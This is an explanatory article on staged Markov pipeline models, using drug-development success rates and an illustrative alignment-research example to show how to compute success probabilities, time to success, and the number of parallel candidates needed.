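# Markov pipeline models for expected time to success and required portfolio size

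## What a staged pipeline model is

A staged pipeline model is a probability model of research in which most attempts fail. Each candidate (a drug, vaccine, technique or line of research) moves through a fixed series of stages, and each stage has a probability of success and a duration. A planner can use these numbers to estimate how likely it is that at least one candidate succeeds, when the first success will come, and how many candidates have to run in parallel to make a success likely enough. Drug companies and global health funders plan with these models, and the same arithmetic applies to any research with recognisable stages and a high failure rate.

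### Stages, gates and end states

A stage is a period of work that ends in a gate, which is a test the candidate passes or fails. A stage's transition probability is the chance that a candidate in that stage moves on to the next.

Drug development is the standard case because it is already divided into stages. Laboratory and animal studies come first, followed by three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 tests it in larger groups and compares it with the alternatives. The company then applies for approval (in the United States, through a New Drug Application), and the regulator decides.

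Lo and Siah (2021), in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, draw this process as a chain of states. The chain has five stages, from pre-clinical work to the New Drug Application, followed by "approval". At each stage, a candidate moves to the next state with probability p or to "discontinuation" with probability 1 − p. Approval and discontinuation are absorbing states, meaning states that a candidate never leaves, and every candidate ends up in one of them. The model therefore assumes that no company revives a drug it has dropped. For research in general, the two end states are "succeeded" and "abandoned".

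To calculate with this picture, the modeller makes the Markov assumption that what happens to a candidate next depends only on its current stage, not on how it got there. If one drug enters Phase 3 after showing a large effect in Phase 2, and another enters after two delays and barely passing Phase 2, both have the same chance of passing Phase 3 in the model.

That is a simplification, and sometimes a bad one. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* gives one reason, which is that each earlier decision to continue or stop changes the mix of compounds that reach the later trial. A company that lets weak compounds through Phase 2 should expect a lower pass rate in Phase 3. A modeller can account for this by splitting Phase 3 into "Phase 3 after a strong Phase 2" and "Phase 3 after a weak one", each with its own probability, but must then estimate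 more numbers, each from fewer cases.

The Markov assumption concerns each candidate's own past, not whether candidates tend to fail together. Lo and Siah keep the Markov chain but drop the separate assumption that drugs fail independently.

Time needs separate treatment. In the most basic Markov chain, which moves in fixed time steps, a drug three years into Phase 2 would be exactly as likely to finish next month as one that entered yesterday. That is a poor description of a clinical trial. Lo and Siah therefore draw the length of each phase from a probability distribution of its own and use the chain only to settle where the drug goes afterwards. (Mathematicians call this arrangement a semi-Markov process.)

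### Multiplying along the chain

The simplest calculation is to multiply the transition probabilities. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, quote the industry figures for 2011 to 2020, which come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drug programmes. Of the programmes in Phase 1, 52.0% went on to Phase 2. From Phase 2 to Phase 3 the rate was 28.9%, from Phase 3 to an application for approval 57.8%, and from application to approval 90.6%. So

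0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079,

or 7.9%. This product of the remaining transition probabilities is the candidate's overall success probability, p. The word "remaining" matters. A drug that has already reached Phase 3 has only two gates left, and its p is 0.578 × 0.906, about 52%.

Of 1,000 programmes that start Phase 1 at these rates, 480 stop there, 370 stop in Phase 2, 63 in Phase 3 and 8 at regulatory review, which leaves 79 approvals. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, but more programmes stop in Phase 1 because all 1,000 enter it and only 520 reach Phase 2.

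The 7.9% is a success rate for development programmes, not the chance that a drug works. A programme is usually defined as a drug paired with a single disease, as in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018). That paper counts a phase as a success only if the sponsor goes on to the next one, so a drug that did well in Phase 2 but that the sponsor then dropped for lack of a market counts as a failure. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) lists lack of market potential as a leading cause of discontinuation.

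The figure also averages over very different diseases. In the Biomedtracker data for 2014 to 2023, overall success ranged from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, with cancer at 4.7%. The average across all diseases had fallen to 6.7% by then, the product of phase rates of 47.3%, 28.0%, 55.0% and 91.8%. Chancellor finds the largest change in Phase 1, where the pass rate dropped from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and attributes it to companies looking for early signs of efficacy at a stage that used to be mostly about safety. The Phase 2 and Phase 3 rates also fell, though by less, even though a stricter Phase 1 should pass on stronger candidates.

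The estimated success rate also depends on the counting method. Wong and colleagues applied two methods to the same records for 2000 to 2015. Multiplying the observed phase rates gave an overall success rate of 6.9%, and tracing each programme's whole path gave 13.8%. The two methods should agree when the records are complete, but these records have gaps. If a drug has records in Phase 1 and Phase 3 but none in Phase 2, path tracing counts a Phase 2 pass, and the phase-by-phase method omits it.

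Schuhmacher and colleagues distrust multiplying phase success rates for a related reason. It handles trials that merge two phases and drugs that skip one badly. They counted active ingredients entering the pipeline and first approvals coming out at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022, and found an average success rate of 14.3%, with each company weighted equally. Pooling the companies' 274 approvals over 2,092 ingredients gives 13.1%. Part of the gap between these rates and 7.9% arises because the two studies define success differently. An ingredient tested against five diseases and approved for one counts as a single success here, but as one success in five attempts in the other study.

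The 7.9% is also a product of rates from different generations of drugs, so it is not necessarily the success rate of any actual group of drugs. A drug takes roughly eight to ten years from its first human trial to approval, so many of the drugs that reached the Phase 3 gate between 2011 and 2020 had entered Phase 1 before 2011. The choice of rate affects the required portfolio size, since a planner who uses 14.3% instead of 7.9% will conclude that a little over half as many candidates are enough.

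### Where the approach came from

Work on how many research efforts to run in parallel began with weapons development. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, objected to the Air Force's centralised management of research. They argued that avoiding duplication is not necessarily a virtue when nobody can tell which design will work. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, traces the literature on parallel research back to this work. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, turned the argument into a mathematical model to examine how many competing projects the Air Force should run and what that number depends on.

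His example was the atomic bomb. According to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the American authorities at first supported five ways of producing the fissionable material and took four of them into production. The apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation was among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled its production plant eleven months later.

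In an article of 1961 Nelson gave a small worked case, which Scherer retells. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million, and the test shows whether the design is good (probability 0.4) or poor (0.6). A good design needs another 20 months and $50 million to finish, a poor one another 50 months and $100 million. With a single prototype the expected time is

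20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months.

With two prototypes the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the expected time falls to

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months.

The expected cost also falls, from $90 million to $88 million, because with a second prototype the Air Force can often avoid finishing a poor design. From the third prototype on, each addition shortens the expected time but raises the expected cost. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number of prototypes is three.

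Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single one and left out the option of trying designs in turn. Suppose the Air Force builds one prototype at a time, starts another only if the last one is poor, and stops after three. The expected cost is then $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time is 65.7 months, which running prototypes in parallel would shorten.

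In Nelson's example, every fighter eventually flies and only the date and cost are uncertain, so the example doesn't address the first of the three questions, whether there will be a success at all. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1968), in *Parallel and sequential R&D strategies*, used a model of two approaches to study the case in which an approach may fail outright. The following year, *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* added studies of actual projects and a computer simulation of the manager's choice. Lenfle quotes their definition of a parallel strategy as the pursuit of two or more distinct approaches to one task when the success of any one would be enough. Because one success is enough, a planner should compute the probability of at least one. If a second success is worth as much as the first, the planner should compute the expected number of successes instead.

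Models of drug pipelines with several stages came later. In *Structuring the New Product Development Pipeline*, Ding and Eliashberg (2002) asked how many approaches a company should fund at each stage when every one may fail and one success captures nearly all the profit. Their motivating case was an AIDS vaccine. By early 1998, the US government's infectious disease institute had run 29 early trials of 19 candidates, while individual companies rarely pursued more than three at once. Ding and Eliashberg applied their model to real drug projects and concluded that the pipelines of the firms they studied were too narrow.

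They also reproduce the rule of thumb that marketing textbooks offered at the time. Working backwards from one successful product through the pass ratios, it calls for 2 products at national launch, 4 in test markets, 8 in development, 16 concepts and 64 ideas. But the rule treats the ratios as certain. Each idea has a 1 in 64 chance of success, so if the ideas fail independently, the chance that all 64 fail and the company gets no successful product is (63/64)^64, or about 37%.

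Terry, Yamey and colleagues (2018), in *Funding global health product R&D*, describe the Portfolio-to-Impact model, a spreadsheet built around diseases of poverty. It takes a success rate and a duration for each phase and returns the expected number of launches and their timing. It has separate figures for eleven types of product, and they vary widely. Under its assumptions, a vaccine on a proven platform has a 9.1% chance of getting from pre-clinical work through Phase 3, which takes about 9.5 years. A vaccine that needs a completely new approach has a 2.8% chance and takes 12.5 years. The model is deterministic, so it gives the average number of launches but not the chance of having none.

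Lenfle's more basic complaint is that the whole tradition treats approaches as rivals to be listed at the start and then chosen from. The managers of the Manhattan Project added approaches as they went and combined others. For example, the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation used together. A chain in which each candidate passes or fails alone cannot represent two partial successes that together make a full one. A planner who expects such a combination can enter it as a separate candidate, but only once someone has thought of it.

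### Alignment agendas and the running example

An alignment agenda is a line of research that aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended. Like a drug programme, it starts as an idea, has to work in small tests before anyone relies on it in a large system, and can fail at any point. A funder or laboratory dividing researchers among several agendas would want the same three numbers as a vaccine planner, and timing may matter more, since a method that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be no use. The inputs are much weaker, though, because drug planners can take their transition probabilities from thousands of past programmes, while for alignment agendas somebody has to judge what the stages are and how often candidates pass them.

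The running example has three stages and uses round numbers to make the mathematics easier to follow. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real field.

| Stage | Mean duration | Transition probability | Candidates entering, of 1,000 | Candidates abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 2 years | 0.4 | 500 | 300 |
| 3 | 3 years | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

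One hundred of the 1,000 succeed, so p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%, which is close to the rate the drug industry long used as its benchmark. p rises to 0.2 once a candidate passes the first gate and to 0.5 once it passes the second.

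## One candidate: the chance of success and the time it takes

Multiplying the transition probabilities gives a candidate's chance of success. A planner also needs to know how long a candidate will use staff and money, and how long a success takes. In the running example, these times are 2.6 years and 6 years. One calculation from the theory of absorbing Markov chains gives both.

### The transition matrix and the fundamental matrix

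The transition matrix lists every possible move. Each row is a candidate's current state, and each column is the state it enters after the next gate.

| From | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Succeeded | Abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stage 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stage 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Succeeded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Abandoned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

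The last two rows contain a 1 because a candidate never leaves an end state. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, divide such a matrix into blocks. Block Q holds the moves from one stage to another, and block R holds the moves from a stage to an end state:

```
    | 0   0.5  0   |        | 0    0.5 |
Q = | 0   0    0.4 |    R = | 0    0.6 |
    | 0   0    0   |        | 0.5  0.5 |
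```

Powers of Q show where the surviving candidates are after a given number of gates. Q² has a single entry other than zero, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the chance that a candidate from stage 1 is in stage 3 after two gates. Q³ contains only zeros, since no candidate is still in a stage after three gates. Adding these chances over all steps gives the expected number of visits to each stage:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

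I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), which counts the candidate's starting stage. Mathematicians call N the fundamental matrix. The inverse appears for the same reason that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a chapter of a free online textbook, proves that the sum is finite whenever a candidate can reach an end state from every stage. It also shows that NR gives the chance of finishing in each end state.

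| Starting in | Visits to stage 1 | Visits to stage 2 | Visits to stage 3 | Chance of success | Chance of abandonment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stage 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Stage 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a new candidate, the chance of success is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, since only stage 3 leads to success. The chance of abandonment is 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

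If candidates can only move forwards or fail, the matrix gives the same chance of success as multiplying the stage probabilities together. It becomes useful when candidates can repeat a stage. Kemeny and Snell's example is a four-year college where, each year, a student drops out with probability 0.2, repeats the year with probability 0.1 and moves up with probability 0.7. The chance of graduating is (0.7/0.9)⁴, or 37%. Multiplying the four yearly chances of moving up gives only 24%, because it leaves out students who repeat a year and later graduate.

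The same thing happens in the running example if a third of the candidates that fail the second gate repeat stage 2. A candidate in stage 2 then moves to stage 3 with probability 0.4, repeats stage 2 with probability 0.2 and is abandoned with probability 0.4. The first row of N becomes (1, 0.625, 0.25), and the overall success probability rises from 0.1 to 0.125.

The expected visits can also weight the cost of each stage. Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* that a company pays for a stage only if the drug reaches it, which helps explain why research that fails so often can be profitable. They estimate that this saves about 74% of the cost of committing to every stage in advance, assuming that 7% of drugs succeed and late trials make up 80% of the cost (0.93 × 0.80). That looks too high, because drugs that fail in a late trial still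 incur its cost. In their data, 45.6% of the drugs that enter laboratory work reach Phase 2 and 15.7% reach Phase 3. Even if all of the late-stage cost fell in Phase 3, the 84.3% of drugs that never get there would save only 67% of the total cost (0.843 × 0.80).

### Time to exit and time to success

The expected time to exit is the expected number of visits to each stage times the stage's mean duration, added up over the stages:

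1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 years.

The expected time to exit is the figure to use for staffing. A laboratory that starts ten candidates a year should expect to have about 26 in progress at any time. For a candidate that has just entered stage 2, the expected time to exit is 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 years. This is longer than for a new candidate because a candidate that has passed the first gate is more likely to reach the three-year stage.

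If the candidate succeeds, its expected time to success is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 years, because it must complete all three stages. The expected time to exit is less than half that, so a planner who mistakes it for the time to success will expect results too early.

The two figures fit together as follows. Suppose that the stage durations are fixed. Half of all candidates exit after one year, 30% exit after three years and 20% exit after six, and half of that last group succeed. The candidates that fail take 2.22 years on average, and

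0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 2.6.

The mean time to exit is 2.6 years, but no candidate exits at exactly that time, and the standard deviation is 1.9 years. Kemeny and Snell warn that means are often unreliable guides in absorbing chains for this reason.

A third quantity, the expected time to success without the condition that the candidate succeeds, is infinite. LibreTexts' *Transience and Recurrence for Discrete Time Chains* defines the time to reach a state as infinite if the chain never gets there. In the running example, the candidate has a 0.9 probability of never succeeding, which makes the average infinite. The expected time becomes finite if the planner replaces each failed candidate with a new one. Running candidates one at a time takes 2.6/0.1 = 26 years on average to produce a success, and running several in parallel shortens this.

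Discounting is another way to combine chance and time in one finite number, because a failure counts as zero. If a success loses 5% of its value for each year of delay, a candidate with a 10% chance of succeeding after exactly six years is worth 0.1 × 0.95⁶ = 0.074 of an immediate success. Aryal and colleagues value drugs this way. They estimate that an approved drug is worth $2.16 billion for smaller companies. In their model, a drug entering laboratory work has a 6.6% chance of approval, and the delay reduces the value of an approval by 38%, so the drug's expected value before development costs is $88 million.

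### How long each stage lasts

The expected times depend only on the mean duration of each stage, but the chance of success before a deadline also depends on how much the durations vary.

With fixed durations, every success in the running example arrives after exactly six years. The usual mathematical alternative is an exponential duration, for which the chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long the stage has already lasted. If the mean is m years, the chance that the stage is still running after t years is e^(−t/m). With exponential stages, the process is a continuous-time Markov chain.

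The total time T for a successful candidate is then a sum of three exponential durations. If their means a, b and c are all different, the chance that T exceeds t is a weighted sum of three terms, e^(−t/a), e^(−t/b) and e^(−t/c). The weight on the first is a²/((a − b)(a − c)), and the other two follow the same pattern. For means of 1, 2 and 3 years,

P(T > t) = 0.5e^(−t) − 4e^(−t/2) + 4.5e^(−t/3).

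The mean is still six years, but half the successes now arrive within 5.2 years and 7% take more than twelve. Multiplying by the overall success probability of 0.1 gives the chance that a new candidate will have succeeded by a given date (illustrative):

| Years after the start | Fixed durations | Exponential durations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 10% | 5.9% |
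| 10 | 10% | 8.7% |

Both versions of the model have the same mean time to success, but one gives no chance of success within five years, while the other gives a chance almost half that of eventual success.

The fast successes in the exponential column are mostly an artefact. An exponential duration is more likely to fall in the first month than in any later one, so a stage with a mean of three years has a 15% chance of finishing within six months. A trial that follows patients for two years can't finish that soon. The error matters more in a large portfolio, where the first success tends to be one of the fastest.

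One remedy is to divide the stage into several exponential steps in a row, with the gate after the last one. Four steps averaging nine months each still take three years on average, but the chance that all four finish within six months is only 0.5%. This keeps the Markov property but requires four times as many states. The other remedy is a semi-Markov model with a more realistic distribution of durations. Lo and Siah use the log-normal distribution, which makes very short durations rare and allows some very long ones. A log-normal stage with the same mean and spread as the four steps has about a 0.02% chance of finishing within six months.

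The evidence against exponential durations is weaker for slow projects. Wong, Siah and Lo found in *What Are the Chances of Getting a Cancer Drug Approved?* that some cancer trials took up to 16 times the median for the same disease. An exponential duration has a 1 in 2¹⁶ (1 in 65,536) chance of exceeding 16 times its median. The paper's data set has 108,248 trial records, so one or two such cases would not be surprising even if durations were exponential.

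### Testing the model on drug histories

Aryal and colleagues provide detailed records for checking these assumptions. They use Cortellis, a commercial database, to follow drugs at companies listed on US stock exchanges from laboratory work ("discovery") to approval, up to August 2019. Each record covers one drug for one disease in one stage. After dropping unusually short and long stays in a stage, they have 13,766 records.

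| Stage | Advanced | Discontinued | Fell silent | Still running | Pass rate | Mean stay, months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 972 | 390 | 2,558 | 2,518 | 71.4% | 36.4 |
| Phase 1 | 660 | 373 | 560 | 1,074 | 63.9% | 32.1 |
| Phase 2 | 364 | 690 | 816 | 1,231 | 34.5% | 36.5 |
| Phase 3 | 309 | 215 | 117 | 307 | 59.0% | 31.2 |
| Application | 501 | 38 | 26 | 47 | 92.9% | 13.3 |

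The pass rate is the number that advanced divided by the number that either advanced or were discontinued. The five rates multiply to 8.6%.

Stays that ended in success lasted 15.4 months on average (median 11.8), and those that ended in discontinuation lasted 25.8 months (median 22.2). These averages pool all the stages, so a different mix of stages could explain the gap. But Aryal and colleagues find that successful stays were shorter within every stage, in a larger sample that includes unlisted companies. They suggest that promising drugs move faster. Slow reporting may also contribute, since companies have some freedom over when to announce bad news.

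Exponential stages cannot reproduce the difference in average duration between passes and failures. In a continuous-time Markov chain, a candidate has a constant chance of passing and a constant chance of failing each month. The probability that an exit is a pass therefore doesn't depend on when the exit happens, so passes and failures take equally long on average. A semi-Markov model can reproduce the difference if it first draws the outcome of a stage and then a duration that depends on that outcome.

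A model that uses one duration per stage for both outcomes overstates the time to success when failures take longer than passes. In the running example, suppose the mean durations stay at 1, 2 and 3 years but a failure takes 1.68 times as long as a pass, the ratio in the drug data. A pass then takes about 0.75 years in stage 1, 1.42 in stage 2 and 2.24 in stage 3, so the time to success is 4.4 years instead of 6. The time to exit is still 2.6 years, because the overall mean duration of each stage is the same.

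The opposite mistake is to apply durations from successful projects to failures as well. In the same example this gives a time to exit of 1.9 years, and the planner would budget for about a quarter less work than the portfolio requires.

The bias also appears in the drug data. The mean stays in the table add up to 149.5 months, or 12.5 years, from discovery to approval. Aryal and colleagues also fit a model that estimates the time to success separately in each stage. Its discount factors for smaller companies correspond to a delay of 9.4 years. The true mean should be slightly higher, since discounting gives extra weight to early arrivals, but it is probably well below 12.5 years.

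When failures take longer than passes, a candidate's chance of success also depends on how long it has already spent in its current stage. Suppose that in stage 1 of the adjusted example, the durations of passes and failures are exponentially distributed, with means of 0.75 and 1.25 years respectively. A candidate still in stage 1 after two years then has a 25% chance of passing the gate, down from 50% at the start, and its overall success probability has halved to 5%.

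In the fitted model too, the rate at which drugs advance falls by about a third with each year spent in discovery or Phase 1 and by about 18% with each year in Phase 2. It is roughly constant in Phase 3. The rate could fall without individual drugs getting worse with age, because if drugs differ in quality and the good ones advance first, the ones that remain will be weaker on average. Either way, a planner who cannot observe quality directly should give a candidate that has been stuck for years a lower probability of advancing than a new one.

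The Markov assumption also requires that a drug's record in earlier stages not affect its later chances, which is harder to test. The larger sample covers 53,495 projects, but only 81 have records in all five stages, and 84.5% appear in just one. The overall rate of 8.6% therefore combines results from mostly different drugs. Aryal and colleagues also fitted a model that lets a company's unexplained strengths in one stage carry over to the others, and they could not rule out a correlation of zero. That is mild support for treating the stages separately, but it concerns companies, so it is weak evidence on whether a drug that barely passed Phase 2 will do worse in Phase 3.

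For large companies, multiplying the average success rates for each stage gives 8.2%, while calculating each drug's probability of success first and then averaging gives 8.5%. The first figure is slightly too low because some drugs, such as those for certain diseases, have better than average chances in several stages at once.

### Projects without a recorded outcome

About two thirds of the records in the table are censored, meaning they have no recorded outcome. We know that each of these projects lasted at least until it was last observed, but not how or when it ended.

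The usual method for a project that is still running is to count its time so far but not count an exit. If the chance of exit per month is constant, the estimated mean duration is the total time in the stage divided by the number of completed exits. The 6,438 discovery records have a mean of 36.4 months, but only 3,920 of them ended, even if projects that went silent are counted as ended. The estimate is 6,438 × 36.4/3,920, or about 60 months. The simple average of 36.4 months is too short because it treats unfinished stays as finished.

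Leaving out unfinished projects also biases the pass rate if passes are quicker than failures. Suppose half the candidates in a stage pass after 12 months and the other half fail after 24. Someone who collects the data 18 months after they all started will find only passes. This bias may partly explain why the raw approval rate in Aryal and colleagues' data rises from 6.4% in the 2000s to 11.0% in the 2010s. After adjusting for unfinished projects and for changes in the mix of companies and diseases, they find rates of 7.7% and 7.2%.

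Over a whole pipeline, the bias is in the opposite direction, because most failures happen in early stages and so come sooner than successes. In the running example with fixed durations, suppose that candidates started at a steady rate over the past ten years. Only those that started at least six years ago can have succeeded by now, while those that fail the first gate do so after one year. Among candidates with a known final outcome, the success rate is therefore 5.4% instead of 10%. Multiplying the pass rates of each stage still gives 10%, because passes and failures within a stage take equally long in this version.

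In the cancer figures from Wong and colleagues, the product of the phase rates is also higher than the rate calculated directly. Their rates for the three phases, 65.0%, 38.0% and 24.1%, multiply to about 6%, but their direct rate from Phase 1 to approval is 3.3%. They attribute the difference to how they handle missing outcomes. Missing outcomes can also make the direct rate higher than the product, as they did in the team's figures for all diseases.

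The hardest cases are the projects that "fell silent", for which Cortellis recorded no activity for more than a year and no formal end. Most of them have probably been abandoned. Aryal and colleagues could compare the database with the US trial registry for 1,136 silent projects in the larger sample. The trial had typically finished 2.3 years before Cortellis marked the project as inactive. Silent projects therefore appear to spend longer in a stage than they did, and the 60-month estimate for discovery is also too long.

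How a modeller classifies these projects matters more than any other choice in this section. If silence counts as failure, the pass rate for discovery falls from 71% to 25%, and the product of the five pass rates falls from 8.6% to 0.9%. The fitted model's approval rate for smaller companies is 6.6% if silence is a separate outcome, 2.7% if silent projects count as still running, and 0.3% if they count as failures.

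Aryal and colleagues prefer the 6.6%, because silence follows a different pattern over time from announced failure. But they calculate it by dividing successes by successes plus announced failures, so it is the chance of approval among projects with an announced outcome. When they value drugs, they treat silent projects as worth nothing, like failures. A planner who wants to know how many of the candidates started today will succeed should also count silent projects as failures and expect a rate below 6.6%. The 0.3% is probably too low, though, because some silent projects may have continued at another company, and the data set leaves out 3,252 cases in which a drug skipped a stage, all of which were successes.

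Some projects stop because the money runs out. In Lo and Siah's simulated drug fund, a drug that passes a gate enters the next stage only if the fund has enough cash left after paying its debts. Otherwise the fund puts the drug on hold, and it may sell drugs early to raise cash. A drug on hold needs a waiting state in the model, which adds to the time to success without changing the chance of passing the next gate. A sold drug disappears from the fund's records but may still succeed elsewhere, so its outcome is censored. Because all the drugs draw on the same cash, each drug's progress depends partly on the others, which a separate chain for each candidate cannot represent.

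Past shortages of money can also make candidates look worse than they are. Suppose that, in the running example, one in ten candidates that pass the first or second gate cannot get money for the next stage. The transition probabilities estimated from the records will then be 0.45, 0.36 and 0.5, and the overall success probability will be 0.081. A funder who intends to pay for every candidate that passes should use the original 0.1. This correction is valid only if the shortage affected good and bad candidates equally. Investors often withdraw first from the projects they find least convincing, in which case many of the unfunded candidates would have failed anyway.

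## How many candidates are needed if they fail independently

A portfolio fails only if every candidate in it fails. If candidates fail independently, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances of failing. For n candidates that each succeed with probability p, the at-least-one probability is therefore

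1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A planner usually has a target in mind and wants to know n. Setting the expression equal to the target and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. In the running example a new candidate has p = 0.1, so a 90% target requires ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 = 21.9, or 22 candidates. The same formula works for candidates that are already part-way through, with p = 0.2 after the first gate and 0.5 after the second (illustrative):

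| Target | New candidates | Past the first gate | Past the second gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| 95% | 29 | 14 | 5 |
| 99% | 44 | 21 | 7 |

If candidates tend to fail for the same reasons, the planner needs more than this, and sometimes no number is enough.

The marketing textbooks' rule of 64 ideas for one product amounts to starting 1/p candidates, which is ten in the running example. Ten candidates produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is only 65%. There is a 35% chance of no success, a 39% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The portfolios with more than one success bring the average up to one. The chance of at least one success hardly depends on p, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as p gets smaller.

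When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the required number of candidates is about 0.7/p for a 50% target, 2.3/p for 90%, 3/p for 95% and 4.6/p for 99%. A planner who wants to be 95% sure of at least one success should therefore start enough candidates to produce about three successes on average.

Near-certain success requires many candidates because each one adds less to the chance of success than the one before. In the running example, the first candidate adds ten percentage points, the 22nd adds about one and the 44th about a tenth of a point. Every 22 additional candidates reduce the remaining chance of failure by a factor of about ten.

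Because n is roughly proportional to 1/p, an error in p changes n by about the same factor. For a 90% target, the two estimates for drugs, 7.9% and 14.3%, give 28 and 15 candidates.

### Candidates with different chances

Real portfolios are mixed. If the candidates have success probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the at-least-one probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to plan with. Each candidate contributes −ln(1 − p), and the contributions have to add up to at least −ln(1 − target), which is 2.303 for a 90% target. In the running example, a new candidate contributes 0.105, one past the first gate contributes 0.223, and one past the second contributes 0.693.

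Suppose a laboratory already has one candidate in stage 3 and three in stage 2. Together they contribute 0.693 + 3 × 0.223 = 1.363. The remaining 0.940 requires nine new candidates, so the laboratory can reach its target with 13 candidates in total instead of 22.

By this measure, a candidate in stage 3 is worth 6.6 new ones, even though its chance of success is only five times as high. Five new candidates and one stage 3 candidate both average half a success, but the five new ones have only a 41% chance of producing at least one success, because some of their average comes from cases where two or more succeed.

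For the same reason, a planner who gives every candidate the average p will underestimate a mixed portfolio's chance of at least one success. Ten candidates with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance of at least one success. If one has a 50% chance and the other nine have 5.6% each, the average is still 10%, but the portfolio's chance rises to 70%.

### Expected launches and the chance of a launch

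The Portfolio-to-Impact model, the spreadsheet for diseases of poverty, adds the candidates' success probabilities instead of multiplying their failure probabilities. The sum is the expected number of launches, meaning products that pass Phase 3. It is usually not a whole number, and Terry and colleagues advise rounding it for presentation because a product either launches or doesn't.

*Pipeline analysis of a vaccine candidate portfolio for diseases of poverty* (Gunn, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) applies a later version of the model to the portfolio of the European Vaccine Initiative, a non-profit developer. The portfolio had 18 candidates against six diseases. Advancing each candidate until it failed or launched would cost about $470 million and yield an expected 0.69 launches by 2031.

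The paper describes such figures as launch probabilities, "where 1.0 is 100% probability of a launch". This is a mistake, because the figures are expected counts, which can exceed 1. In the first version of the paper, Gunn, Bandara and colleagues (2019) correctly labelled the same results "cumulative expected launches".

The success rates in the paper are enough to calculate the actual probability, assuming independence:

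| Candidates | Number | Chance of launch, each | Expected launches | Chance that all fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zika and Nipah, Phase 1 | 2 | 22.2% | 0.444 | 60.5% |
| Shigellosis, Phase 1 | 1 | 7.0% | 0.070 | 93.0% |
| Malaria and leishmaniasis, Phase 2 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.080 | 92.2% |
| Malaria, Phase 1 | 8 | 1.0% | 0.080 | 92.3% |
| Malaria and leishmaniasis, pre-clinical | 3 | 0.41% | 0.012 | 98.8% |
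| All | 18 | | 0.69 | 47% |

The chance of at least one launch is thus about 53%. The gap between the expected number of launches and the chance of at least one widens as the expected number grows. Gunn and colleagues' most optimistic run has 0.96 expected launches, but the chance of at least one is about 66%, not 96%. That run also uses a Phase 1 success rate of 70% for the hardest vaccines. This rate comes from the Initiative's own records, in which a Phase 1 trial counts as a success even if the next step is another Phase 1 trial.

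Even the 53% may not be the relevant figure, because two candidates, for Zika and Nipah, account for nearly two thirds of the expected launches, and neither would help against malaria. The 13 malaria candidates, five of them for malaria in pregnancy, have only a 14% chance of producing at least one launch.

*Analysis of the health product pipeline for poverty-related and neglected diseases* (Bandara, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) applied the model to the whole field. It found 754 products in development and 207 expected launches by 2031. Extra launches for one disease cannot make up for a shortage in another, however, and 16 products that experts considered important would still be missing.

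Bandara and colleagues round the expected count down, so 2.7 launches become 2 and anything below 1 becomes 0. This is conservative when the count is large but misleading when it is near 1. One of their key findings is that the 2019 pipeline should produce HIV and tuberculosis vaccines, while the 2017 pipeline should not. A rise from 0.95 to 1.05 expected launches would be enough to cause that change. With many candidates that are each unlikely to succeed, the same rise would increase the chance of at least one launch only from 61% to 65%.

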